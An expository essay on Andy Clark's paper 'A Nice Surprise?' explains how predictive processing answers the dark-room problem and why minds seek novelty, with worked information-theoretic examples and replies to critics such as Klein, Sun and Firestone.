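# Andy Clark's "A Nice Surprise?": why a mind that minimises prediction error would seek novelty

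## The dark-room problem and the theory it is aimed at

*A Nice Surprise? Predictive Processing and the Active Pursuit of Novelty*, by the philosopher Andy Clark, appeared in the journal *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, online in September 2017 and in print in 2018. It examines predictive processing, the theory that brains perceive, learn and act by predicting their sensory input and reducing the errors in those predictions. Such a brain ought to avoid surprises, yet people seek them out in art, games and mountaineering. Clark argues that the theory is compatible with this behaviour but cannot explain it alone. He holds that no goal defined purely in terms of information accounts for human curiosity, and that most of the explanation lies in bodily needs, evolved structure and, above all, a human-made culture that keeps giving people new things to predict.

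Clark was answering the dark-room problem, an objection that critics had raised for years. How serious the objection is depends on the details of the theory.

### How predictive processing works

The theory starts from a problem in vision. Because of distance, noise and objects that hide other objects, the same pattern on the retina can have many possible causes. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) describes the proposed solution, which is that the brain interprets its input using a model of the things that cause it. Theorists call this model generative because it uses information about things such as cats, desks and screens to generate predictions of the input they would cause.

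The model has levels. In Clark's example of reading, a low level represents pen strokes, a higher one letters and a still higher one words. Each level predicts the activity of the level directly below it. The difference between the predicted and actual input, called prediction error, travels back up, and the level above revises its predictions until the error falls. Suppose a hurriedly written mark could be "ev" or "w". If the current hypothesis at the word level is "went", that level predicts a "w". The strokes fit well enough, so the reader sees a "w" without noticing the ambiguity.

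Part of the model comes from evolution, and the brain learns the rest from the same prediction errors. Knowing grammar helps in guessing the next word of a sentence, and Clark points out that a neural network that keeps guessing the next word and correcting itself also learns a surprising amount of grammar. The brain needs no separate teacher because it can check each prediction against the next moment's input.

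Brains need some way to discount misleading errors. Sims imagines someone who wants to measure the long-term growth of tourism in Rio de Janeiro and takes the count during the Olympics. The count will be far off the forecast, but it would be a mistake to rebuild the forecast around it. In predictive processing, how much influence an error signal has depends on its precision, which is its estimated reliability. Formally, precision is the inverse of the signal's variance. For example, if one signal has a variance of 4 and another has a variance of 1/4, their precisions are 1/4 and 4, so an error of the same size counts sixteen times as much in the second signal. Even a large error has little effect if its precision is near zero.

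These estimates shift with the task. A collector examining a coin under a bright light gives high precision to tiny visual discrepancies, since one of them might expose a fake. A listener in a noisy room gives low precision to discrepancies in the sound and lets predictions fill in the words that the noise drowns out. On this account, paying attention to something means raising the precision of errors about it.

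So far this is a theory of perception. It becomes a theory of behaviour because a brain can remove an error either by changing the prediction or by changing the world (or at least its own view of the world). Clark imagines predicting that he sees his cat. This produces an error, because his eyes are pointing at something else. He can predict instead that he is seeing the computer screen, or he can turn his head and eyes until the cat, who is beside him on the desk, comes into view.

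To turn the head, the brain predicts the sensations in muscles and joints that the movement would bring, and reflexes then produce the movement that makes the prediction true, so no separate motor command is needed. At first the neck is still, and the signals from it contradict the prediction. Sims explains that the brain gives these signals very low precision, because otherwise it would abandon the prediction and the head would not move. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind much of the mathematics, uses the term "active inference" for this account of action, in which an agent moves to make its own predictions come true.

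Theorists disagree about how much of the mind works like this. Some apply the theory to a limited set of perceptual and motor processes, others to everything the brain does, and Friston extends it to all living things as the free-energy principle. The evidence has not settled the disagreement. Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, reports that support for the main versions is still mixed, partly because researchers define terms such as "prediction" and "precision" so loosely that many of their claims are hard to refute. The theory's scope matters to the dark-room problem because a theory of vision alone implies nothing about where an animal will go. The problem arises when theorists use the reduction of error to explain what the animal does, and it gets worse as they leave less for other drives to explain.

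### Why not a dark room?

The dark-room problem is an objection to the theory that everything an animal does serves to reduce prediction error. Unchanging input is the easiest to predict, so if the theory were true, an animal should find the nearest dark, quiet room and stay there, predicting its input correctly until it starved. Real animals forage, play and explore instead, so critics conclude that something other than reducing error must drive them.

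Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the objection at length in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Christopher Thornton, who argues the critic's side, derives the problem from the question of where an agent gets its probabilities. If the agent attends only to raw sensory data and takes the frequencies of those data as its probabilities, its best policy is to shut the data out. A review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raising the objection again, arguing that a life in the dark is a biological dead end.

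According to Sims, the argument assumes that all stimulation is at least slightly surprising and that all action reduces surprise. Defenders of the theory usually accept the premise about action and reject the one about stimulation. Their case depends on what "surprise" means.

### Surprisal and the standard reply

In information theory the surprisal of an event is

surprisal = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that a given model assigns to the event, and the answer comes in bits. A certain event has a surprisal of 0 bits, heads on a fair coin has 1 bit, and every further halving of the probability adds another bit. Surprisal is not the feeling of surprise. When a magician smuggles an elephant on stage the audience gasps, although, for a magic show, an elephant is not so very improbable.

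An event's surprisal depends on the model used to predict it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal sits in a dark room. A model that only forecasts the next moment in that room will eventually give "still dark" a probability close to 1, so the darkness has a surprisal of about 0 bits. Another model covers the animal's whole life and the situations in which such an animal finds itself. If this model gives "unfed and motionless in the dark" a probability of 1/1024, or 1/2^10, the surprisal is 10 bits. If it gives "moving about and feeding" a probability of 1/2, that condition has a surprisal of 1 bit, and the animal lowers its surprisal by 9 bits when it leaves the room to feed. The critic calculates surprisal with the model of the room, while Friston uses the model of the animal's whole life.

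Friston, Thornton and Clark wrote their 2012 reply as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher, respectively. The core of the reply is Friston's distinction between H(s), the average surprisal of the sensory input alone, and H(s|m), the average surprisal given the model m that the agent embodies. A dark room makes H(s) very small, but agents reduce H(s|m). An agent whose model predicts a rich and changing world will find the room surprising and leave at the first chance. Friston compares this agent to a spectator who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty. The empty ground is easy to predict from one moment to the next, yet the spectator is at a loss until it turns out that the match is tomorrow. The reply also covers cave animals, whose models make darkness probable and therefore unsurprising.

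Friston uses "model" broadly, to include the body as well as the brain, so a light receptor tuned to certain wavelengths counts as an assumption about the light. Learning adjusts this model within a creature's lifetime, and natural selection adjusts it across generations. The creatures that survive are those that "expect", in this wide sense, the food and movement that keep them alive.

Thornton still objects that if the theorist may choose the probabilities freely, almost any behaviour will count as reducing surprise, and the hypothesis comes close to being true by definition. He imagines four camera robots at a football stadium that all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. One wanders into a back room and ends up in front of a tartan flag, because a checked pattern is the least surprising thing to look at under its model. Another detects a pink elephant on the pitch and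 flees. Friston answers that the theorist doesn't choose the probabilities. He says that for a given environment, one model has the lowest average free energy (a quantity that is never smaller than surprisal and that the brain can reduce in its place), and that selection favours that model.

Clark agrees with Friston that the dark room does not attract creatures like us. But many species share a wood, and he cannot see how the free-energy principle could determine which of them is its best inhabitant. He concludes that the main thing left to explain is how we became creatures like us, and he doubts that every important feature of the human mind can be traced to minimising free energy.

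In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, including Friston, called the dark-room problem a mere misunderstanding of the word "surprise". They treated why people go to exhibitions and look for artists they do not know as a separate question. Clark's 2017 paper divides the puzzle further, into three versions, only one of which concerns starving in a dark room.

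The numerical example shows a weakness in the reply. Predictive processing is a theory of learning, and a model that learns should adapt to the dark. If the animal somehow survived there for months, the probability it assigns to being "unfed and motionless in the dark" ought to rise. If that probability reached 1/2, the surprise would fall from 10 bits to 1, and the animal would be comfortable in the room. To avoid this conclusion, defenders must hold that some expectations do not change with experience. Schwartenbeck and colleagues explicitly fix the agent's beliefs about the states it will end up in, whatever it senses. That rescues the reply, but it is odd to call an expectation a prediction if no evidence can change it.

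### Clark's doubt in 2015

Clark took up this oddity on 17 December 2015 in *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, the last of a short series of blog posts about his book *Surfing Uncertainty*. He admits that the idea that we all predict food and water seems "plainly false". In a famine, a person may predict that there will be nothing to eat and still go on searching. Some deeper part of the brain may inevitably predict a meal, whatever the person consciously believes, but Clark doubts that anything so deep is a prediction, and it seems to him more like the healing of skin.

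The comparison comes from Clark's book *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016). He writes that it would be misleading to say the body predicted an unbroken membrane when a cut closes, and that the shape of a fish embodies expectations about the flow of seawater only in a strained sense. He treats our need to breathe air and the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot plate the same way. He puts "expectations" in scare quotes for all such cases, and uses the word without them for the predictions that a generative model in the brain issues to match the incoming signal.

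An animal's needs and build thus help to determine which prediction errors can arise and which of them matter, and the brain predicts and corrects within those limits. An animal built to keep itself fed is not attracted to the dark room, and we can explain this without assuming that it predicts it will eat.

Clark is not certain of this. He remarks that someone brought up on Newtonian space would have had trouble with talk of curved space-time, and that a stretched use of "prediction" might prove worthwhile in the same way. The animal leaves the room on either view, so the choice does not matter for the simplest form of the puzzle, but it does affect how much the theory explains. If Friston is right, prediction explains why the animal leaves. On Clark's view, prediction explains how the animal finds the door, but much of the reason it wants to leave is something other than prediction.

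The post leaves open how motivation fits into the theory. A desire for food, play or novelty might itself be a prediction that there will be food, play or novelty. Or the theory might need to be combined with another theory that covers value, desire and cost. Clark saw promise in attempts to explain desire through precision, but wrote that "the jury is again out". A reader, John Poland, commented on the post to ask why people enjoy a good plot twist, which defeats their predictions. Clark answered by citing evolved habits of exploration and the way art trains its audience to expect novelty, an early sketch of the argument in the 2017 paper.

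## Clark's argument, step by step

Clark names three versions of the puzzle. The Death Trap is the original objection that an agent minimising prediction error would starve in a dark room. In the Boredom Trap, the agent finds food because it expects food, but it seems bound to seek only the input it already expects. In the Merely Modest Exploration Trap, the agent does explore, but only because exploring is useful, for instance in case its usual food runs out. People appear to want novelty beyond any such use, and whole traditions in art and entertainment depend on the pleasure of being surprised. Clark calls this third version the hardest to describe and potentially the most damaging.

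Clark argues that predictive processing should help make sense of what people enjoy, even though it describes events in the brain that nobody is aware of. He says that our experiences depend on those events, and that a good theory of the events should make the experiences intelligible. He therefore can't defend predictive processing by saying that it has no bearing on enjoyment. He has to make sense of the attraction of novelty, as well as show that the mathematics permits an agent to explore.

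### The Death Trap: what "expecting food" amounts to

Clark accepts the standard reply, that creatures like us expect to move about and eat, but calls it underspecified. Like Thornton, he worries that a theorist can make any behaviour count as optimal by choosing suitable priors, the probabilities an agent assigns before it has any evidence. He cites a proof by the statistician Lawrence Brown.

The proof in Brown (1981), *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces*, covers only a class of statistical problems, most of them estimation problems. Wikipedia's *Complete class theorem* explains that theorems of this type apply to admissible rules. A rule is admissible if no other rule is sometimes better and never worse. Every admissible rule matches the choices of a Bayesian with some prior and some utility function, or is a limit of such rules. The theorems don't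 guarantee this for inadmissible rules.

Clark's point still holds, because active inference also treats an agent's goals as priors. If a man hops everywhere on his left leg, a theorist can give him a prior that makes hopping probable, but this explains nothing, since the theorist got the prior by watching him hop. Saying that we eat because we expect food has the same defect, unless there is evidence for the expectation other than the eating.

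Clark looks for that evidence in the body. The brain constantly receives signals about the gut, blood sugar, temperature and much else, and it predicts these together with sights and sounds. A dark room reduces only the signals from outside. As an animal in the room goes without food, its blood sugar drifts away from the predicted level, and sitting still does not reduce that error. This change also alters the precision of other errors, so a smell of food that a well-fed animal would ignore now directs the hungry animal's movements.

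Much of this control of precision happens below the cortex. The best-studied example is the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that seems to regulate how strongly areas of the cortex influence one another. Clark follows the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa, who argues that older brain structures and the newer cortex influence each other, rather than the cortex being in control. Together these systems bias the brain towards signals that matter for survival. Clark treats saying that the animal "expects" food as harmless shorthand for these processes.

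This improves on a bare prior because physiologists can measure blood sugar and record from the pulvinar, so theorists can no longer choose whatever probabilities fit. It also suits Clark's middle position on the theory's scope. Sims argues in *The Problems with Prediction* that wide versions of the theory are well equipped to explain why an animal seeks its proper niche, but leave it puzzling how systems with little like a mind could minimise surprise. Narrow versions avoid that puzzle but have more trouble explaining why an animal seeks its niche. Clark keeps prediction in the brain and uses the rest of the body to supply what the narrow versions lack.

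The drawback is that precision now means two things. It began as an estimate of how reliable a signal is, but a blood sugar reading is more important in a starving animal than in a fed one without being any more reliable. Clark describes precision as a signal's estimated "importance or reliability" and does not separate the two. If a signal's importance determines its precision, then the theory now includes something like value under another name.

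### The Boredom Trap

An animal could keep its blood sugar up and still lead a very dull life. Clark takes his statement of this problem from Schwartenbeck and colleagues, who ask how minimising surprise could explain art, music, poetry or humour. He also cites Tom Froese and Takashi Ikegami, who suggested that a brain that works this way might end up in "catatonic withdrawal from the world".

Clark extends the answer he gave for food. The loops between the cortex and older brain structures include reward systems, which can make moderate novelty matter to the animal as food does. In the comments under *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, he had described the simplest rule that would have this effect, in which a state loses value the longer the agent stays in it. An agent with this rule predicts that it will move on, and acts to make the prediction true.

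People differ in how strongly they feel the urge to explore, and Clark thinks these differences may be useful. A population is more robust if most members exploit the resources they know while a few take risks and forage further afield. The biological claim needs some care, since selection does not generally favour a trait because it benefits the species. The mixture could still persist if, for example, explorers did well only while they were rare.

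Schwartenbeck and colleagues had a mathematical answer of their own. They give each policy, meaning a rule for choosing a series of actions, a value:

value = H[P(s|π)] + Σ P(s|π) log₂ P(s|m)

Here P(s|π) is the probability of ending in state s under policy π, and P(s|m) is the probability that the agent's fixed goals assign to that state. (The logarithms are natural; base 2 gives the answer in bits.) The first term is the entropy of the outcomes, which grows as the policy spreads probability more evenly across them. The second is higher when the policy leads to outcomes the agent wants.

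They illustrate the balance by comparing a chocolate bar with a car. Suppose, with invented numbers, someone likes four chocolate bars equally, so each has a goal probability of 1/4. Always buying the same bar scores 0 − 2 = −2 bits, while choosing evenly among the four scores 2 − 2 = 0 bits, so it is better to vary the choice. Now suppose one car has a goal probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each. Always choosing the favourite scores about −0.04 bits and choosing evenly scores about −3, so the buyer should stick to the favourite.

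The formula explains why an agent would seek variety without adding a separate preference for it. But varying among familiar options falls short of seeking new ones. The entropy term is as large on the hundredth round of the same four chocolate bars as on the first, whereas a curious person would have looked for a fifth. Schwartenbeck and colleagues themselves say that their formalism is not sufficient to explain the appreciation of fine art.

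Clark thinks his answer to the Boredom Trap is progress, "but it is not enough". Reward circuits explain how novelty attracts us, but not why evolution gave us those circuits. The obvious explanation is that exploring helped our ancestors survive, and this leads to the Merely Modest Exploration Trap.

### Should the goal be a different one?

Clark credits this last worry to Bill Phillips. The ideal state for an agent that minimises prediction error is one with no error at all. This ideal seems opposed to what the psychologist Abraham Maslow called self-actualisation, the need to keep growing as a person. One response is to say that the brain has a more expansive goal, and Clark examines two candidates.

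Daniel Little and Friedrich Sommer proposed in 2013 that agents maximise the mutual information between their sensory input and their internal estimate of its causes. This is the amount by which the estimate reduces uncertainty about the input:

mutual information = H(S) − H(S|E)

where S is the input and E the estimate. In a dark room H(S) is 0, so there is no uncertainty to reduce and the score is 0. Static on a television has a very large H(S), but no estimate helps to predict it, so the score is again 0. If a screen shows one of eight pictures equally often, H(S) is 3 bits, and an agent that can narrow the next picture down to two equally likely candidates scores 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Such an agent will look for input that varies a great deal and that it can nevertheless predict. Clark connects this with experiments in which infants attended most to moderately predictable events.

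The other candidate is learning progress. Oudeyer and Smith (2016), in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, suggest that the brain rewards a fall in prediction error rather than a low level of it. If an agent's error on some activity drops from 0.8 to 0.6, it receives a reward proportional to 0.2. If the error stays at 0.1 because the activity is too easy, or at 0.9 because it is too hard, the reward is zero. The agent starts with the activity it is learning fastest and moves to the next most promising one when progress levels off. Its interests therefore depend on what it already knows. A rattle fascinates a four-month-old but bores an older child who can predict everything it does. The agent gets no reward for staying in a dark room, because it makes no learning progress there.

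Oudeyer and Smith think curiosity is only one of an animal's drives. It competes with hunger, fear and the search for mates, and they expect its weight to vary between species. Where survival is hard, caution will usually outweigh curiosity. Human children are protected for a long time, so they are free to play.

Clark agrees that curiosity-driven learning is important, especially in humans, but denies that it is an alternative to minimising prediction error. An agent that explores now will make better predictions later, so the pressure to reduce error over long periods already favours exploration. Later modelling by Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019) supports him to some extent. In *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, they showed that different kinds of information gain emerge when they model behaviour as minimising surprise.

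The trap may also be less serious than Clark makes it. He contrasts valuing novelty for its use with valuing it for itself, but a creature may do better if it doesn't keep the use in mind. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, argues that where rewards are rare or misleading, an organism can learn more efficiently by ignoring them and exploring. Evolution could then have favoured a desire for novelty for its own sake because that desire was useful. This would explain why the desire feels unconnected with any benefit, but not why it extends to opera.

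### Tiles, puzzles and information-theoretic subversion

Clark's main argument against changing the goal is that it wouldn't help. He claims that whatever informational quantity an agent pursues, some environment would supply it endlessly through an activity we would consider trivial. He calls this information-theoretic subversion.

Clark imagines an agent who maximises mutual information and has a stock of small coloured tiles, finite but too large to exhaust in a lifetime. She arranges them into ever larger patterns and learns each one well enough to predict what she will see when she looks left. Her score rises at every step. She still eats, drinks and mates, because older bodily drives make her do so, but Clark thinks her life is as limited as the one in the dark room, only "somewhat more psychedelic". For the agent who pursues learning progress, he imagines a dark room with a computer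 screen that shows simple (but not too simple) puzzles. She steadily improves at each puzzle until the next one appears.

He says that the point is "perfectly general" and holds even for goals that change over time or include some randomness. Two examples can't establish that, and he gives no proof, but here is a sketch of one. Entropy and mutual information depend only on probabilities, so they stay the same if we relabel events one for one. If we replaced every note a musician hears with a coloured tile and kept all the statistics the same, her score on any such measure would not change. Music and tiles would therefore satisfy a goal defined purely in terms of information equally well.

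Clark's examples show that simple informational goals can be met in trivial ways, but it is less clear that every informational goal can. To score as high as the musician on a demanding enough measure, the tiles would have to reproduce all the structure of the music, and arranging them might then amount to composing. Similarly, someone who solves a thousand puzzles of one type on the screen becomes good at them and stops improving. To hold her attention for life, the puzzles would have to keep changing in kind, and at some point it would be hard to distinguish using the screen from getting an education.

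Another difficulty is that Clark judges his two agents by whether they flourish, which concerns what is good for people, whereas the dark-room problem was about what motivates them. Someone might be motivated entirely by learning progress and live well because her surroundings happened to be interesting. Clark mentions in a footnote that addiction and some obsessive behaviours come close to subversion. If so, these cases suggest that people do have a goal that the wrong environment can subvert. He also suspects that a sceptic can always find some notion of flourishing that a given theory fails to account for.

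The argument does establish that an informational goal cannot guarantee a rich life by itself. Whether the agent's life is rich also depends on the environment in which it pursues the goal, and Clark's positive proposal is about that environment.

### Designer environments

Most people never end up like the woman with the tiles because, Clark argues, humans minimise prediction error in surroundings that they keep rebuilding. He calls these designer environments, and his examples include mathematics, fashion, dance, sailing and the mobile game *Pokémon Go*. A pianist learns to reduce errors about melodies and the movements that produce them, and a mathematician does the same for numbers and theorems. In both fields, people write things down, criticise them and pass them on. These practices keep producing new pieces and new problems, so people have to keep learning. Clark expects the process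 to sustain itself, since people trained in an altered environment go on to alter it further.

The woman with the tiles has no such company. With other people around, she would eventually meet someone who criticised her patterns, taught her to make mosaics or took her sailing.

A referee pointed out that immersion in a tradition often limits novelty. Clark answers that culture regularly both limits and encourages novelty, and that limits can themselves produce something new. He cites case studies by the philosopher Michael Wheeler in which new equipment and the acoustics of particular rooms constrained musicians in ways that led to new forms of music. This is plausible, but it makes the proposal harder to test, because Clark doesn't say which traditions will widen people's interests and which will narrow them. His account therefore fits both stagnant and inventive traditions.

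Clark sees "no reason to think" that culture must serve some informational goal of its own when it sends people exploring. If it did, the puzzle would start again. He argues that the drive to reduce error need only explain why we have mechanisms that can assign value to whatever project we take up. Which projects we take up depends on social and intellectual history, including its accidents. In his view, this history provides most of the explanation of the modern mind.

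Clark makes a large concession here. In the 2012 conversation between Thornton, Friston and Clark, Thornton complained that the free-energy principle could not explain such "contingent influences" but needed them to be fully working. Clark now agrees that these influences provide most of the explanation. He avoids the complaint only by claiming that prediction explains less than Friston says it does.

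### Does culture explain curiosity or depend on it?

Culture cannot be the origin of curiosity. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017) point out in *The feeling of grip* that many animals explore and play without art or science. Infants also shake rattles long before anyone has taught them to value novelty. Clark mostly avoids saying that curiosity comes from culture, and he describes it as a feature of much animal behaviour. But when he asks how policies that favour visiting many states "get a foothold in the first place", he suggests that the answer may lie in human-built environments. This must be wrong for the simplest such policies, because animals had them before humans built anything.

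Clark also has to explain why people want to predict new things, since having new things available is not enough. A new novel creates no prediction error for someone who leaves it on the shelf, and a pianist who has mastered Bach could play Bach for the rest of her life. Clark answers that people who grow up in designer environments learn to assign high precision to states that open up many new possibilities, and that discoveries made in this way bring rewards in evolutionarily old parts of the brain. So his account depends on reward circuits that already respond to discovery and that culture can then train and direct.

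Over a longer period, culture could also have strengthened curiosity. Oudeyer and Smith cite work suggesting that evolution favours a reward for learning itself when conditions change quickly, and human social life changes much faster than genes do. Modest curiosity might have produced a little culture, which made more curiosity useful. On this view, culture explains why human curiosity is so strong and why it takes the forms it does, which is most of what Clark needs. His proposal would then also predict that people seek less novelty in societies where practices change slowly than in societies where they change fast, but Clark does not make this comparison.

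Clark is least convincing when he argues that culture protects us. He writes that our practices "more-or-less immunize" us against subversion, but somebody would have to design the puzzle screen in his own example. Slot machines already supply a stream of small uncertainties to people who play them for hours. The drive to reduce prediction error doesn't favour a conservatory over a casino, and designers who profit from repeated play have a reason to build casinos. Any protection probably comes from variety, because someone with many pursuits and companions is unlikely to become absorbed in just one. That protection would weaken if a single activity took up most of a person's time.

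## Objections from philosophers and psychologists, and the replies

We usually explain an action by a belief and a desire. A woman drinks because she wants to quench her thirst and believes that water will do it. In the most ambitious versions of predictive processing, a single prediction replaces both. She predicts that she is drinking, and she moves in a way that makes the prediction true. Critics doubt that predictions can do what desires do. Their favourite example is the dark room, which an agent without desires seems to have no reason to leave.

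### Klein on hunger

A common defence is that brains reduce prediction error on average and in the long run. According to *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind?*, error will rise after a while in the dark room because we don't expect to be hungry, thirsty or lonely. The philosopher Colin Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, objects that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". He imagines lying in the room with his eyes shut, where he can easily predict that he will get hungrier and hungrier and then die.

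The objection also applies to Clark's answer that a starving animal's blood sugar produces errors that sitting still cannot reduce. If the animal learns to expect falling blood sugar, those errors disappear and it no longer has a reason to look for food.

Defenders can reply that some predictions can't be changed by evidence. If "I drink water when I'm thirsty" is one of them, a thirsty person has to drink, because she can't remove the error by revising the prediction. But people go without drinking when they learn that the water is unsafe, or when they are fasting or on hunger strike, apparently by revising this very prediction. The prediction could include these exceptions, but nobody is born knowing the rules of a religious fast, and the list would never end.

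Klein later turned this into a dilemma, which *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) summarises. To explain action, the theory needs predictions that resist evidence, but those same predictions must change in response to it to explain how people learn that something is no longer worth doing. A theory that treats desires as separate from beliefs has less trouble, because someone who hears that the tap water is contaminated can start to prefer bottled drinks while her beliefs keep following the evidence.

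Klein concludes that the solutions on offer within predictive coding are "either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable". The drinking rule illustrates both faults. The short version is wrong about the hunger striker, and a version with enough exceptions to be right about everyone would be too long for a brain to use.

Klein allows that Friston's free-energy principle might escape his objection, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real organisms. In a footnote to *What do predictive coders want?*, he gives one reason for caution: an animal can exist without being well adapted, since a change in the environment could make it sterile without killing it. Natural selection depends on reproduction, and Klein thinks the principle has very little to do with reproduction. This weakens Friston's claim that selection favours whichever model has the lowest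 free energy.

Klein also has a more practical worry about speed. In *Predictive Processing*, a letter he archived but did not publish in a journal, Klein (2020) imagines opening the front door and finding an elephant. The higher levels of the brain receive only the error in their prediction. If that error is a single bit meaning "wrong", the brain must keep guessing, like a parent who offers a fussy toddler one food after another, and an animal that meets a lion has no time for that. If the error describes the whole difference between the guess and the elephant, it contains enough information to specify the elephant, and the brain could have sent that information in the first place.

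This objection seems weaker to me than the one about hunger. Sending a detailed error signal takes a lot of resources only when the brain's predictions are badly wrong, and most of the time there is little to send. Klein himself accepts that error signals work well in some local systems, such as movement control.

### Self-prediction and self-reinforcement

The dispute reached a wider audience in 2020 through an exchange in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The psychologists Sun and Firestone opened it in May with *The Dark Room Problem*. They cite Clark's paper for the point that not everything that draws people out of dark rooms is useful exploration, even in the long run. People dance, ride rollercoasters and give to charity, for example. Clark raised this point as a puzzle and answered it with his argument about culture, which Sun and Firestone do not discuss.

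They mainly criticise Friston's reply that a dark room is surprising because we do not expect to be in one. They agree that this gives an agent a reason to leave, but they worry that the same kind of reply would explain anything, and they compare it with an episode in the history of psychology.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that people do what past rewards have reinforced. Noam Chomsky pointed to things that people do without any obvious reward, such as talking to themselves, making music in private or imitating the sound of a car. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false, because talking to oneself is not really rewarding, or trivially true, because we could say it of any behaviour. Sun and Firestone see the same dilemma in the claim that minds minimise prediction error. Either it is false, because we don't in fact predict how long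 we will linger in rooms, or it is trivial, because "prediction" has become a word that fits everything. We could then explain dancing, for example, by saying that we predict we won't stay still.

Thornton had made much the same complaint in 2012. To answer it, defenders have to say where the predictions come from, which Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark try to do in *Controlled Optimism*. They hold that brains make "optimistic predictions", which assign a high probability to good outcomes, and that an agent acts on these predictions when they have high precision. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth. Other predictions gain it through repetition, as habits do, or through social learning, when a child adopts the goals of parents and friends. Precision also rises when an agent reduces its errors faster than it expected.

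On this account, no ranking of predictions is permanent. A hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have higher precision than expectations about food. A child who thinks of herself as brilliant at maths may work hard to make that true, but if she keeps failing she will revise the prediction, and what worked as a goal will become an ordinary belief about herself. This is a direct answer to Klein, because it lets the same prediction resist evidence at one time and yield to it at another.

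Van de Cruys and colleagues also argue that the charge of triviality applies to their critics. In their view, saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable is no more informative than saying that they do it to reduce prediction error. They claim that their own account is testable because, once we have described an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from reducing long-term error.

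Their best evidence is the placebo effect. Patients who confidently expect pain relief tend to get some, with changes that reach the spinal cord, and the effect varies when experimenters manipulate the patients' confidence. Because the experimenters control the expectation before observing the result, they don't have to infer it from the behaviour. The letter contains no similar evidence for dancing or charity. Fully describing one person's initial expectations would also be an enormous undertaking, so the claim of testability is hard to fulfil in practice.

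In 2015 Clark doubted whether our deepest bodily expectations were predictions at all. But *Controlled Optimism*, which he later co-wrote, allows for a deep-set expectation of adequate blood sugar that lasts throughout a famine, and treats it as a prediction like the others.

### Expected free energy

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, defend the theory differently. They argue that an agent can keep its errors low over a long period only if it knows its surroundings, so it should accept some error now in order to learn. They express this through expected free energy, a score that an agent gives to each plan it might follow. In one common form,

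G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

Expected information gain is how much the agent expects the plan to reduce its uncertainty. The second term depends on the agent's preferences, written as probabilities, with higher probabilities for outcomes it likes better. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest G.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is sitting in a dark room it knows well. Outside the door there is either a garden or a street. The agent thinks these equally likely, and by going out it would find out for certain. Its preferences are 0.4 for the room, 0.3 for a garden and 0.3 for a street. It learns nothing by staying, while going out would settle a choice between two equal possibilities, which is worth ln 2, or 0.693. In natural logarithms the scores are:

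staying: G = −0 − ln 0.4 = 0.916

exploring: G = −ln 2 − ln 0.3 = 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511

Exploring has the lower score, so the agent goes out, even though it prefers the room to a garden or a street. If it finds a garden, it has nothing more to learn, so the score for going out rises to 1.204, and the agent returns to its room and stays there.

This formula stops rewarding exploration once the agent has nothing left to learn, unlike the 2013 formula of Schwartenbeck and colleagues. The example shows how someone who is neither hungry nor averse to the dark could still leave a dark room.

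But the result depends on the preferences. In this example the agent explores only if its preference for the room is below 0.5. With preferences of 0.6 for the room and 0.2 for each alternative, staying scores 0.511 and exploring 0.916, so the agent never opens the door. Thornton's question about who chooses the probabilities then becomes a question about who chooses the preferences. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, report that researchers have hardly studied this question, although in their simulations the choice affected how much an agent learned about its surroundings.

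Seth and colleagues say that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics. If it didn't, they would simply have added curiosity to the theory as an extra assumption. The derivation is less straightforward than they suggest. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) warns that it is common but not entirely correct to describe expected free energy as the free energy an agent expects in the future. It refers readers to work by Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, Seth's three co-authors on *Curious Inferences*, for the reason. Practice also differs from the theory. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) points out that existing methods usually find the best plan with specially designed search procedures, whereas on Friston's principle the same process of inference that does everything else should also choose the plan.

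### The Homeostatic Room, the drinker and the favourite song

Sun and Firestone answered both replies in a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They counter the appeal to optimistic predictions with a "Homeostatic Room", a dark room with a drip that supplies the right nutrients, a thermostat that keeps the right temperature, and equipment for every other bodily need. All the body's optimistic predictions come true there, yet Sun and Firestone doubt that anyone would stay.

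Defenders could add that people also optimistically predict seeing friends and going on hikes. Sun and Firestone object that we can't tell which predictions are optimistic until we know what a person wants, so the theory still seems to need desires. A day of solitary meditation might be an optimistic prediction for an ascetic but a gloomy one for someone else. Van de Cruys and colleagues could reply that "optimistic" is only a label for predictions with high precision, and that they have explained how precision arises without mentioning desires. That would answer the objection to the word, but they would still have to show that these sources of precision produce the ascetic's goals.

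A harder case for them is a man who knows himself well and predicts, before a night out, that he will drink too much. He therefore takes less cash and asks his friends to keep an eye on him. If people act to fulfil their predictions, he should drink more, and his friends, who now share his prediction, should encourage him. Similarly, people who predict a stock-market crash do not try to cause one. Sun and Firestone consider the reply that the man really predicts something else without being aware of it, but they find it implausible that people know so little about their own minds.

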